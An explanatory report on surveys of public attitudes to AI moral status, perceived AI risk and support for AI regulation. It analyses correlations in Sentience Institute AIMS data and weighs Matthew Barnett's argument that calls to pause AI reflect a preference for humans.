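# Attitudes to AI moral status, AI risk and AI regulation: whether they cluster, and why

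## What are the three attitudes, and what would it mean for them to cluster?

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) covers at least three questions: whether AI systems count morally, how dangerous AI is, and how far the law should limit it. Pollsters, psychologists and political scientists have measured all three, mostly in the United States. Fewer have studied whether the answers cluster, meaning that a person's view on one question predicts their views on the other two.

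Two imagined survey respondents show what clustering could look like. Ruth thinks no machine can matter morally. She fears AI will harm people, perhaps everyone, and wants a pause on its development. Omar thinks some AI systems do or will matter for their own sake, expects AI to turn out well, and opposes heavy regulation. If nearly everyone resembled either Ruth or Omar, we could predict a person's other two attitudes from their answer to a single question.

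Views similar to both appear in public debate. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a campaign text from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, warns of a "race to replace" human beings. By the institute's own summary, its 33 principles include human control of AI, no AI personhood, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain egregious harms. Ruth would sign it, but someone who thinks that AI systems can suffer might sign it too, because a person can reject legal personhood for AI without taking a view on its moral status.

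Omar resembles Barnett (2020), who writes *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good using evidence and argument. In an April 2024 post, he wrote that AI systems that do not share human goals have moral value comparable to that of humans. He also explained why he is more optimistic about AI than most people on the forum and less inclined to support heavy regulation. He bases his view of AI's moral value on theories of consciousness, his optimism on the good behaviour of the language model GPT-4, and his doubts about regulation on a history of overregulated technologies. One person can therefore hold all three views without any of them having led to the others.

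### Moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others have reasons to consider its interests. In *The stakes of AI moral status*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such beings moral patients. He asks whether AIs can be moral patients at all, whether some near-term AIs will be, and whether some already are. A survey can easily conflate these questions.

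Answers depend heavily on the time frame. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about "subjective experience", which they defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. The public's median probability that AI systems had it was 5% for the time of the survey, 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100. Someone who gave those three figures would look like a sceptic or a believer depending on which year they were asked about.

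Beliefs about an AI's mind are also distinct from views about what people owe it. Psychologists use the term mind perception for attributing agency, such as planning, or experience, such as feeling, to something. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 people rated AI systems alongside animals, objects and humans. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock, but held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. People can blame a car without thinking it deserves good treatment, so a question about an AI's responsibility is a poor measure of the moral status people give it.

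Philosophers disagree about how mind and moral status connect. In a review of recent books on the subject, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that many philosophers think some kind of consciousness is sufficient for moral status, but they list the ethical implications of consciousness among the things we do not know. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) contrasts views that base moral status on an entity's properties with relational views, which hold that it emerges through social interaction. Surveys mostly avoid this dispute by measuring moral concern, which is how much a respondent says an entity's treatment or welfare matters.

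Legal rights are a further step. Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents to suppose they were confident that an AI had subjective experience. Even then, support was lowest for autonomy and for civil and political rights such as voting, and higher for protections such as respect and cover under the law. Respondents were split over whether anyone should protect the welfare of such systems for its own sake. A June survey of registered voters, reported in The Lion's *Poll* (2026), asked a blunter question. It found that 77% wanted AI always to remain a tool under human control, and 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Some of the 77% may well object to cruelty toward a sentient machine, but the question didn't let them say so.

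### Perceived risk

Perceived risk is how likely or how severe a person thinks harm from AI is. Someone may think human extinction from AI is very improbable but still rank it as the worst danger because it would be so bad. Someone else may expect AI to destroy many jobs but consider that bearable. A single general survey question cannot separate likelihood from severity. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, respondents placed AI on a seven-point scale from "Always an opportunity" to "Always a risk".

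The kind of harm a question asks about matters as much. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, reported by The Pulse of NH in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk of many jobs disappearing, and 33% a high risk of human extinction. A few days earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of people concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Differences between the samples explain little of a gap that wide. More probably, people who think extinction is unlikely but dreadful also say they are concerned about it. Moral concern for AI could therefore correlate differently with each of these questions.

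Perceived risk can also include harm to AI systems themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, lists "AI welfare and rights" among AI risks, meaning the treatment of potentially sentient AI systems. One expert thought catastrophically bad decisions on this subject were reasonably likely in the 2030s. If a survey counts that worry as perceived risk, people who care about AI systems will score high on risk almost by definition, and the two attitudes will rise together for reasons unrelated to danger to humans. From here on, "perceived risk" means risk to people unless stated otherwise.

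### Support for regulation

Support for regulation means approval of legal limits on AI, which vary in strength. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) separates stronger regulation, such as an immediate ban, from softer measures that limit some applications or slow development without direct enforcement. In its US data, people who perceived more risk favoured both. The distinction still matters for describing opinion, because a person may want AI to slow down but not stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarises its September poll as showing that this is what Americans want.

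Regulations also differ in whom they protect:

- Rules that protect people from AI include independent safety standards, mandatory shutdown mechanisms and a pause on development. Ruth wants these.
- Rules that protect AI systems would forbid cruelty to them, for instance, or grant them legal standing. Omar might favour these while opposing everything on Ruth's list.
- A ban on creating sentient AI (sentience being the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad) could serve either purpose. One supporter wants to spare the machines suffering, and another thinks sentient machines would be a threat.

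Many people may support such a ban out of fear. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of public respondents agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14% disagreed. So knowing that someone supports a ban on sentient AI is not enough to tell whether they care about AI.

It is also unclear how many people want a ban on sentient AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66% of a nationally representative US sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI in late 2024. The figure comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the three run at the nonprofit Sentience Institute. In the May 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, only 31% of the public agreed with government bans on AI with subjective experience and 41%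 disagreed, although 66% wanted immediate regulation. Part of the difference arises because the AIMS percentage excludes everyone who answered "no opinion", while the other survey counts undecided respondents in the total. The questions were also worded differently.

A correlation between two attitudes may also partly reflect overlap between the questions used to measure them. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), a set of experiments, measured perceived harm and "AI caution", meaning support for bans, on separate scales. One caution item was about a ban on developing sentience, and the experiments also varied sentience. To check whether this overlap affected the findings, the researchers repeated the analysis without that item and got consistent results.

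### Correlation, common factors and latent classes

In this report, attitudes cluster if knowing a person's view on one helps predict their views on the others. The usual measure is the correlation between two attitudes, a number between −1 and +1. It is positive if people who score high on one attitude tend to score high on the other, negative if they tend to score low on it, and zero if there is no straight-line relation. The further the correlation is from zero, the more closely the answers follow a straight line.

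If attitudes cluster as they do in Ruth and Omar, moral concern would correlate negatively with perceived risk and support for regulation, while perceived risk and support for regulation would correlate positively with each other. The attitudes would also cluster if the people most concerned for AI were the most afraid of it, but the signs of the correlations would be different. Intuition is an unreliable guide to these signs. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that respondents who perceived more risk from AI were more supportive of its military uses, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

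The size of a correlation needs careful interpretation, because a correlation can be real and still be nearly useless for predicting individuals. In a survey with 1,099 respondents, the size of the representative AIMS sample in 2024, any correlation beyond about 0.06 in either direction passes the usual test of statistical significance. A correlation of 0.2 passes easily. If there were no relation in the population, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero less than once in a billion such surveys.

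A correlation of 0.2 barely helps predict one person's answers. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance (the spread in people's answers) that one attitude accounts for, which here is 0.04, or 4%. Guessing a person's perceived risk from their moral concern, instead of guessing the average for everybody, would shrink the typical error by about 2%. The table illustrates this for answers that follow a bell curve.

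| Correlation | Share of variance | Chance that a person in the top half on one attitude is in the top half on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 80% |

The same calculation can be done for all three attitudes, with each split so that half the population falls on either side. If the attitudes were unrelated, a quarter of people would match either Ruth or Omar on all three by chance. If every pair correlated at 0.2, in the directions Ruth's and Omar's views imply, the share would rise to about 35%, so most people would still match neither.

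Differences between group averages do not establish a correlation across individuals. Pauketat and colleagues put their questions to a second sample, from the online recruitment platform Prolific, and found that average moral concern for AI and average perceived threat were both lower than in the first. This does not show that people with more moral concern for AI feel more threatened, because within each sample the two attitudes could be positively related, negatively related or unrelated.

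When several attitudes correlate, researchers often suppose that a common factor, an unmeasured disposition, produces the correlations. For example, a general mathematical ability would explain why pupils who do well in algebra tend to do well in geometry. Statistical software can check how well one or more factors would reproduce the observed answers. Ladak and colleagues did this with their ratings of agency, experience, moral agency (whether an entity can itself act well or badly) and moral patiency (whether others can wrong it). Four separate factors fitted well, and a single factor fitted poorly. Even a good fit would not show what the factor is, because the software uses only the answers and the researcher names the factor.

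A latent class is a group of people who give similar answers. Researchers infer the classes from the data rather than defining them in advance. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), a study of Latin American surveys, describes each class by the probability that its members give each answer; one class combines high trust in institutions with economic optimism. Applied to attitudes to AI, the method might reveal a class of Ruths, a class of Omars and a large remainder with no consistent pattern.

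A weak correlation, such as 0.2, could mean that everyone leans slightly toward consistency. But it could arise if a fifth of the population held perfectly aligned views and the rest held views that were unrelated to one another, provided that both groups had the same averages and spread. The relations between attitudes can also differ between groups in subtler ways. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), politics mattered more to views on regulation among people who saw AI mainly as a risk than among those who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

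### Four candidate explanations

If the three attitudes cluster at least weakly, there are four possible explanations, and more than one could be true. The claim that partiality toward humans drives the pattern comes mainly from arguments on internet forums, so it is still a conjecture, though a testable one.

- Human partiality means giving human interests or human survival extra weight because they are human. People who reject it should show more moral concern for AI, perceive less risk and support less regulation, so that concern correlates negatively with the other two attitudes and those two correlate positively with each other.
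- People may reason from shared premises, above all the belief that AI is becoming both powerful and minded, which gives grounds to care about it and grounds to fear it. Concern and perceived risk should then rise together, and support for regulation should rise with them where people see it as an answer to the danger.
- A general attitude to AI is an overall liking or disliking of it, apart from any particular belief about it. People who like AI should express more concern for it, see less risk in it and want less regulation, which gives the same signs as partiality.
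- People may adopt the opinions of a group they identify with, such as a political party, a profession or a movement. The signs then depend on which opinions each group happens to combine, and the correlations should weaken among members of the same group.

A positive correlation between concern and perceived risk would therefore count against partiality as the main explanation. A negative correlation would be consistent with partiality, but equally with people simply liking or disliking AI.

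## Do people who see AI as mattering morally fear it more or less?

Respondents to the AIMS survey reported both their moral concern for AI and how threatening they find it, so the two can be compared. In 2021, moral concern for sentient AI was unrelated to caution about developing it. In a supplementary survey in 2023, people with more moral concern perceived less risk and less threat. The 2023 result is more relevant here because it covers fear itself as well as support for bans. It is unclear how strong the relation is.

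### How AIMS measures concern and fear

The Sentience Institute draws a new sample of US adults for each wave of its AIMS survey, through the polling company Ipsos and other survey panels, and weights the answers to match census figures. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who took part in one wave could not take part in a later one. AIMS can therefore show how opinion across the country changed, but not whether any one person became more fearful.

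| Wave | Dates | Respondents | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main 2021 | November–December 2021 | 1,232 | Most moral questions are about "sentient" AI |
| Main 2023 | April–May 2023 | 1,169 | Almost the same questions as in 2021 |
| Supplement 2023 | May–July 2023 | 1,099 | More questions on risk; most moral questions are about AI in general |
| Main 2024 | November–December 2024 | 1,099 from Ipsos and 1,510 from Prolific | Main questionnaire again, with two samples |

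Most of the questions are statements that respondents agree or disagree with. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, averaged the answers to related questions to form indices. Four of them matter here:

- Perceived threat is the average of three statements: that robots or AIs may be harmful to "me personally", to people in the USA, and to future generations.
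- Concern for treatment is the average of six statements. They include that sentient AIs deserve respect, that they belong in the moral circle (the set of beings whose interests count), and that torturing them is wrong.
- Moral concern for particular AIs comes from eleven sliders, each running from 1 to 5. Respondents indicate how much concern they think they should show for companion robots, virtual avatars, digital copies of human brains and so on.
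- Caution is the average of support for three global bans: on developing sentience in AI, on AI-enhanced humans, and on robot-human hybrids.

*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) added an index of existential risk for the supplement. Respondents score high if they agree that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that AI safety is one of the world's most important issues, and disagree that humanity will be able to control powerful AI.

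Some of these indices measure less than their names suggest. Two of the three caution questions are about altered humans, so a person who objects to robot-human hybrids on religious grounds will look cautious about AI. The threat statements are easy to agree with, since almost any technology "may be" harmful to someone. The existential risk index combines beliefs that need not go together. Anthis and colleagues report that 57.2% of those with an opinion thought humanity would be able to control powerful AI, while 47.9% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. These figures total more than 100%, so some people probably agreed with both.

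### No relation in 2021, a negative one in 2023

In the 2021 data, Pauketat and colleagues found no correlation between caution and moral consideration of sentient AI. Respondents who felt more threatened by AI were more cautious. When asked to imagine a future in which sentient AI is widespread, cautious respondents expected the welfare of AI systems to be a less important issue and saw less need for advocacy on their behalf.

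Support for a ban on sentient AI is an ambiguous sign of fear, so we can't conclude from it that concern and fear were unrelated in 2021. Pauketat and colleagues took part of the idea for the caution index from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who has called for a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness to prevent artificial suffering. Among people who share his motive, greater moral concern would go with more caution, but among people who are afraid, it would go with less. These two tendencies could cancel out across the whole sample.

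The 2023 supplement has better measures of fear. Pauketat and colleagues found two clusters in it:

- The risk cluster contains perceived existential risk, perceived threat and caution.
- The morality cluster contains concern for the treatment of AIs, concern for large language models that might come to suffer, the attribution of mind to such models, positive emotions toward AI, and trust in AI.

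People who think AI matters morally seem to fear it less. The three attitudes in the risk cluster correlated positively with one another and negatively with those in the morality cluster. People who supported a "bill of rights" for sentient AIs also tended to score higher on the morality cluster and lower on the risk cluster.

It is harder to tell how much less these people fear AI. Pauketat and colleagues print the coefficients in a colour-coded chart, but in their written analysis they give only the directions and report "some evidence" of a trade-off. The directions alone don't rule out a very weak relation, because in a sample this large even a correlation too weak to be useful can be statistically significant. They mention two sets of benchmarks for the size of a correlation. The traditional set counts 0.1 as small, 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large. The other, based on the results of preregistered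 psychology studies, puts these at 0.04, 0.16 and 0.41. A correlation of 0.16, medium by the second set, would leave more than 97% of the variance unexplained.

The researchers identified the clusters by whether correlations were positive or negative. They ran a factor analysis only on the questions about perceived mind, so nobody has shown that two underlying dispositions would reproduce all the answers in these data. The morality cluster also includes trust and positive emotions, which could simply reflect how much a person likes AI. That possibility needs to be examined separately.

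Pauketat and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that each wave of AIMS links rising caution to falling moral consideration. The 2021 report found no correlation between the two, except between a pair of forecasts about the future. For the main 2023 wave, the researchers suggested a link based on changes in national averages. Of the three, only the supplement shows the pattern of individual-level correlations that the claim requires.

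### Why the two results might differ

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys. Perhaps people had vague and separate opinions about AI's moral status and its dangers in 2021, and connected them after using a chatbot and reading about the risks. But the questionnaires also changed in ways that could have produced the difference.

One change was the removal of the word "sentient" from most of the moral questions. Anthis and colleagues compared the supplement with the main 2023 wave, which kept the word:

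| Statement | Agreement, all AIs | Agreement, sentient AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Deserve to be treated with respect | 55.7% | 71.1% |
| Physically damaging them without consent is wrong | 46.2% | 65.1% |
| Re-programming them without consent is wrong | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| Deserve to be included in the moral circle | 36.2% | 44.6% |
| Should have legal rights | 26.8% | 37.7% |

These differences suggest that respondents were answering two different questions. A person who agrees that damaging a sentient robot is wrong may only be accepting the general principle that it is wrong to harm things that can suffer. They can hold that principle however frightening they find AI, and even if they think no AI will ever be sentient, as 23.8% of respondents did in the main 2023 wave. Without the word "sentient", the question is closer to whether AI systems as the respondent imagines them deserve protection,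 so fear of those systems can more easily affect the answer.

Pauketat and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the survey probably implied that sentient AI was possible, and that some respondents might support protections in principle without supporting AI rights in general. They offered a "no opinion" option partly for this reason. The option helps people who find the question meaningless, but it does not separate those who accept a principle from those who feel concern for actual machines.

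The order of the questions changed too. In 2021, respondents first saw the moral section and the threat section, in random order. In the supplement, everyone answered questions about risk and safety before most of the moral ones. Pauketat and colleagues chose this order so that the moral questions would not influence answers about safety, their main interest. But the risk and safety questions could still influence the moral answers. Someone who has just agreed that AI may cause human extinction may be reluctant to say that AI deserves respect.

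The main 2023 wave could help separate these explanations, because Pauketat and colleagues ran it after ChatGPT's release but with the 2021 wording. If moral concern and perceived threat correlate negatively in that wave too, the new wording and order cannot be the whole explanation. The data are public, so anyone could test this. Comparing perceived threat with moral concern in the 2021 data would also be useful, because caution is a poor substitute for fear.

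### Averages that rise together

Between 2021 and 2023, average fear of AI and average moral concern for it both rose nationally, which seems at first to contradict the negative correlation. Agreement that AI may harm future generations rose from 69.2% to 74.7%, and agreement that it may harm people in the USA rose from 64.5% to 70.4%. Agreement that it may harm the respondent personally rose the most, from 50.7% to 58.7%. Anthis and colleagues report that moral concern also rose for every type of AI they asked about except video game characters.

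The rise in threat is the firmer of these two findings. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, analysed the same two waves and also found that perceived threat had risen. But they name only one of the eleven types of AI, animal-like companion robots, as having gained significantly in moral concern. Both analyses corrected for the large number of comparisons. The rise in the overall concern index that Anthis and colleagues report would remain significant under either correction, so the analyses must have differed in some other way.

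By contrast, agreement with general statements about moral treatment fell slightly. Agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect went from 74.9% to 71.1%, and agreement that they belong in the moral circle went from 48.3% to 44.6%. Neither change was statistically significant, but Pauketat and colleagues saw such figures as a possible sign of a trade-off between attention to risk and moral consideration. So as average fear rose, average moral concern rose or fell depending on the question.

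Neither trend can tell us whether concerned people are more fearful. Suppose a survey with four respondents measures concern and threat on a seven-point scale, and a later survey does the same with four other people:

| | Concern, first survey | Threat, first survey | Concern, second survey | Threat, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Second respondent | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
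| Third respondent | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Fourth respondent | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Both averages rise by a full point. Yet within each survey, people with more moral concern for AI feel less threatened by it, with a correlation of −1. The correlation across all eight people is still about −0.67.

This can happen because the averages and the correlation have different causes. Something that reaches nearly everyone, such as the arrival of capable chatbots, may raise both averages by making AI seem more dangerous and more deserving of concern. The correlation depends on what makes people differ from one another at a given moment, such as how much they trust technology. For the same reason, the averages don't establish the trade-off that Pauketat and colleagues saw in them. If average fear rises while average support for protecting AI falls, the people who became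 more afraid may not be the ones who withdrew their support.

The same applies to the lower averages in the 2024 Prolific sample. In the analysis by Pauketat and colleagues, it averaged 0.43 points lower than the Ipsos sample on the five-point concern scale and 0.30 points lower on the seven-point threat scale. Their standard errors imply that these gaps are roughly 0.45 and 0.17 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much people differ). If we merged the two samples, these gaps would add only about 0.02 to the correlation between concern and threat.

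### Do particular groups combine concern and fear?

A single correlation could also conceal groups with different combinations of attitudes. Mendelová (2023), in *Humans, artificial intelligence and sentience*, a master's thesis at Charles University in Prague, looked for such groups in the 2021 AIMS data. Using latent class analysis, she examined six sets of questions separately and sorted the respondents into three classes each time. On the questions about subservience and threat, 30% strongly agreed that AI may be harmful, and 29% generally disagreed. The other 41% tended to agree that it may harm other people but not themselves. She then ran a seventh analysis, which used people's class memberships from five of the earlier analyses in place of their answers. It produced three overall classes:

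- The first class (38% of respondents) is the oldest and has the least contact with AI. It includes strong supporters of protecting sentient AI, people who oppose protections, and people with no opinion. Mendelová considers it the most fearful class.
- The second class (33%) is the youngest. Its members tend to support welfare standards for sentient AI but not legal rights. They do not feel personally threatened, and they are divided over whether AI may harm others.
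- The third class (28%) is the most supportive of safeguards and legal rights. Most of its members disagree that AI may be harmful, but about a third strongly agree.

None of these classes is made up of people who care about AI and don't fear it. In the third class, the share who strongly agree that AI may be harmful is about the same as in the whole sample. If the classes are sound, people who strongly supported protecting AI in 2021 were more likely to dismiss the threat, but no less likely to feel it strongly.

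There are good reasons to doubt these classes. Mendelová says she found no precedent for building classes out of earlier class memberships. She also used three classes throughout to connect the analyses, although the best number may differ between sets of questions. And some of her figures conflict. She reports that the third class coincides almost perfectly with the strongest supporters of protection, but that 42% of the third class and only 17% of those supporters owned an advanced AI device. One possible cause is an accidental swap of labels, because the software numbers its classes arbitrarily each time it runs. If that happened, the descriptions above may combine the answers of one group with the characteristics of another.

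The first set of questions in Mendelová's thesis contained six about global bans, including the three that make up the caution index. Her analysis of these answers did not divide people into supporters and opponents. In one class people mixed agreement and disagreement, in another they mostly had no opinion, and in the third they chose the extremes in both directions. She repeated the analysis six times and got the same result. People's answers apparently differed more in how they used the scale than in what they thought about bans, which gives another reason why caution was unrelated to moral concern in 2021.

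Simpler comparisons suggest that some groups have both more concern for AI and more fear of it, while others have more of only one. Mendelová found that owners of advanced AI devices were much more supportive of the welfare of sentient AI than other people, and slightly more likely to think AI may harm people in the USA. Summarising the original AIMS results, she notes that women were more likely than men to see danger in the development of sentient AI, and were also more concerned about how people treat it. Older people saw more danger than younger people but were less concerned about how sentient AI is treated.

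The 2024 data are similarly mixed. Pauketat and colleagues estimated how far differences in background could account for the gaps between the Prolific and Ipsos samples. Their results imply that people who often interact with AI or follow stories about it have more moral concern for it and feel less threatened by it. Other kinds of experience with AI are associated with both more moral concern and more perceived threat. These effects are small. Frequent exposure, for example, accounts for about a tenth of a point of the gap in perceived threat on the seven-point scale. The overall correlation between moral concern and perceived threat combines many such influences, some positive and some negative, so it could differ between populations and change as more people use AI.

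### How far could measurement error change the answer?

Even a correct analysis can mislead if the answers do not reflect what people think. The most visible problem in AIMS is how it handles "no opinion" answers. For the 2021 indices, Pauketat and colleagues recorded these as 4, the midpoint of the seven-point scale. These made up 10.8% of answers to the threat questions, 17.0% for concern for treatment and 14.9% for caution. The researchers judged that leaving these people out would weaken the analysis and could bias it if people without opinions differ from the rest.

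Scoring "I don't know" at the midpoint treats it as a view exactly in between. Whether this affects a correlation depends on who gives the answer. When the midpoint is close to the average on both questions, the correlation does not change if the same people answer "I don't know" to both, because they sit in the middle of the distribution. It shrinks if different people give that answer on each question. At the rates of "I don't know" on the threat and treatment questions, a correlation of 0.30 between two single questions would then fall to about 0.26, which is a real loss but too small to erase a substantial relation.

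Random error has a similar effect. People misread questions, guess, or would answer differently on another day. The reliability of a scale is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects lasting differences between people and not such noise. A reliability of 1 means no noise at all. When two scales are noisy, and the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other, the expected correlation is:

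observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first scale × reliability of second scale)

If the true correlation between moral concern and perceived threat were 0.30, and the two measures had reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the observed correlation would be about 0.22 (0.30 × √(0.7 × 0.8)). One attitude would then appear to explain 5% of the variance in the other instead of 9%. Similarly, a true correlation of −0.30 would appear as −0.22. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from AIMS.

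Noise of this kind pulls correlations toward zero but does not reverse them, so it cannot explain why the two clusters in the 2023 supplement correlated negatively. It also cannot easily explain why the 2021 sample showed no correlation. After weighting, that sample was as precise as a simple random sample of 942 people, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.06. With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, any true correlation beyond about 0.09 would usually have been visible.

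A tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content is more serious, because it can hide a negative correlation entirely. In the threat, caution and treatment indices, agreement always counts toward a higher score, so a person who agrees with everything will seem fearful, cautious and morally concerned. If enough respondents do this to some degree, it adds a positive correlation between attitudes that may be unrelated.

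Suppose the habit of agreeing accounts for one sixth of the variance in both concern and caution, and people's real opinions account for the rest and correlate at −0.2. The observed correlation would then be 5/6 × (−0.2) + 1/6 = 0. A modest habit of agreeing could therefore have produced the 2021 result even if more cautious people actually had less concern for AI.

Pauketat and colleagues considered this problem and were reassured that respondents also agreed with less positive statements, such as that AI is threatening and should be subservient to humans. That is good evidence that people were not simply trying to appear kind to machines, but it does not rule out a habit of agreeing, because someone with that habit would agree with the unfriendly statements too. A better check would be to include pairs of statements with opposite meanings and see how many people agree with both.

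Some odd results in AIMS are what we would expect from people who tend to agree or to choose high numbers:

- In 2021, respondents who agreed that most people important to them think AIs cannot have feelings were both more cautious and more morally concerned. Pauketat and colleagues found this hard to interpret and suspected that a single question was too unreliable.
- In the 2023 supplement, people who agreed that "reality matches science fiction" perceived somewhat more risk, but also had more trust in AI and more positive emotions toward it.
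- In 2024, the Prolific sample scored lower than the Ipsos sample on all six indices that Pauketat and colleagues compared, from perceived mind to perceived threat. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and contact with AI explained little of the gap in moral concern.

The habit of agreeing would explain all three of these, and would make concern for AI and fear of it look more positively related than they are. Each also has other possible explanations. People who take science fiction seriously, for instance, may really expect both wonders and disasters.

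For the 2023 supplement, this bias strengthens the case for a negative relation. Agreeing again raised scores on both the treatment and threat questions, so a habit of agreeing would have pushed their correlation upward, but Pauketat and colleagues still found a negative one. If the habit accounted for one sixth of the variance in each index, as in the example above, an observed correlation of −0.1 would mean people's real opinions correlated at about −0.3.

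## Does partiality toward humans explain the pattern?

In the 2023 AIMS data, people who expressed more moral concern for AI tended to fear it less. Partiality toward humans could explain this if it both lowers moral concern for AI and raises fear of it. Researchers have shown that something close to partiality predicts moral concern. There is less evidence that it predicts fear, and its relation to support for regulation is mostly untested.

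### What partiality would predict

Suppose Ruth gives human interests extra weight because they are human. She would rank AI systems below people whatever those systems felt. If machines displaced humans, she would see that as a loss in itself, apart from any deaths. She would also sacrifice a lot to keep humans in charge, so strict regulation would appeal to her.

If Omar rejected that preference, he would judge an AI by what it can feel or want. He could regard a future run by flourishing AIs as good, and he would see less reason to make sacrifices for a delay. Someone who preferred AIs to humans would go further in the same direction.

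Only the prediction about moral status follows directly from partiality. Someone who cares equally about humans and AIs can still expect AI to kill people, and presumably wants to avoid being killed. Partiality is a value, so it should affect how bad people think a takeover would be more than how likely they think it is. The AIMS threat statements, which say that AI "may be harmful" to various people, are closer to judgments of likelihood. If partiality predicts agreement with them, some other process must be involved. For example, people might see AI as a rival group and expect the worst from it.

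Partiality toward humans predicts attitudes to regulation even less clearly, because a person can be partial to the humans now alive without caring much about the species. Such a person may want advanced AI sooner because they hope it will cure diseases.

### Barnett's charge against the case for delay

Matthew Barnett, the forum writer whose views resemble Omar's, argued in 2025 that the usual case for delaying AI rests on an unstated preference for the human species. He was writing about effective altruists, and he reconstructed their argument roughly as follows:

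1. Human extinction would destroy nearly all the value the future could contain, so even a small reduction in its probability is worth an enormous cost.
2. Advanced AI might cause human extinction, and a delay would make that less likely.
3. A delay is therefore worthwhile, even if it postpones medical advances that would save people alive today.

Barnett rejects the first step. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nothing of value behind, but AIs that replaced humanity could build a civilisation of their own. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that an AI civilisation would be worth far less than a human one. Barnett finds that people seldom argue for this premise and concludes that the argument depends on a preference for humans. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, a later forum post, he attributes the conventional view to a bias that "automatically favors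 human beings over artificial entities".

He calls human extinction a devastating tragedy and says he does not want AIs to replace anyone by force. His own partiality is toward living individuals. Two of his main reasons for opposing a pause do not depend on AIs having moral status. He estimates that setting medicine back by a decade could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people, and he thinks enforcing a pause would probably take a great deal of surveillance and coercion.

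Barnett bases his account of other people's reasoning on his reading and on conversations with supporters of a pause, not on a survey. Even if he is right that the argument lacks a premise, that does not show which premise its supporters have in mind. The replies he received suggest several that do not involve favouring humans as such.

Some forum users argued that AIs will probably not care about the things humans care about, whereas the next generation of humans mostly will. Barnett answered that judging the future by "human values" already takes the human side, and suggested replacing the phrase with "North American values" to see how arbitrary it sounds. His answer works against someone who values human goals only because those goals are human, but less well against someone who values, say, friendship and thinks most possible AIs would not care about it.

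A commenter on *A reflection on the posts I have written* drew a related distinction between speciesism and the belief that the criteria for a good successor are "brittle", or easy to fail. Someone could welcome some AI civilisations but expect the one we are likely to get to be bad. The commenter felt uneasy about allying with people who reject every possible successor, but did so because it served the commenter's own goals. So people who support a pause can disagree about whether AIs could ever matter as much as we do.

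Another commenter asked Barnett whether, even if AIs matter as much as humans, it would still make sense to pause and study how to make AIs that are cooperative and less prone to conflict with one another. Barnett replied that people might not spend the extra time well, and that a pause might entrench the favouritism he objects to. They disagree about what a pause would achieve, and neither position requires giving humans special weight.

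A third commenter thought Barnett was moving between three claims: that extinction might be fine if AIs produced more welfare, that harming human-like AIs is as bad as AIs harming humans, and that AI's benefits to living people outweigh its risks. Only the first makes the moral status of AIs a reason to keep developing AI despite the risk of extinction, and Barnett denies holding it in that form. Omar could therefore believe that AIs matter as much as humans without that giving him a reason to oppose safety rules.

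### What the EA Survey found

The reply with the most data came from someone involved in the EA Survey, which asked effective altruists whether most of the expected value of the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological entities.

| Respondents | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 22.2% | about 47% |
| Most highly engaged in effective altruism | 32.7% | 33.6% |
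| Rated AI risk a top priority | 36.6% | 29.6% |

Effective altruists who put AI risk first were more willing to locate the future's value in digital minds than those who gave it a lower priority. Those who rated it a near-top priority answered much like the whole sample, and those who ranked it further down were even less willing. If a preference for the human species were the main reason effective altruists worry about AI, those who put AI risk first should have been the least willing.

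This counts against Barnett's charge but does not refute it. The question concerns digital minds in general, so someone could agree while picturing happy digital people whom humans chose to create, and still dread a future in which AIs had seized power. People can also give AI risk top priority without supporting a delay, since many who work on AI safety hope to make AI safe without stopping it. Effective altruists also think about digital minds far more than most people do, so we cannot generalise from them to the public.

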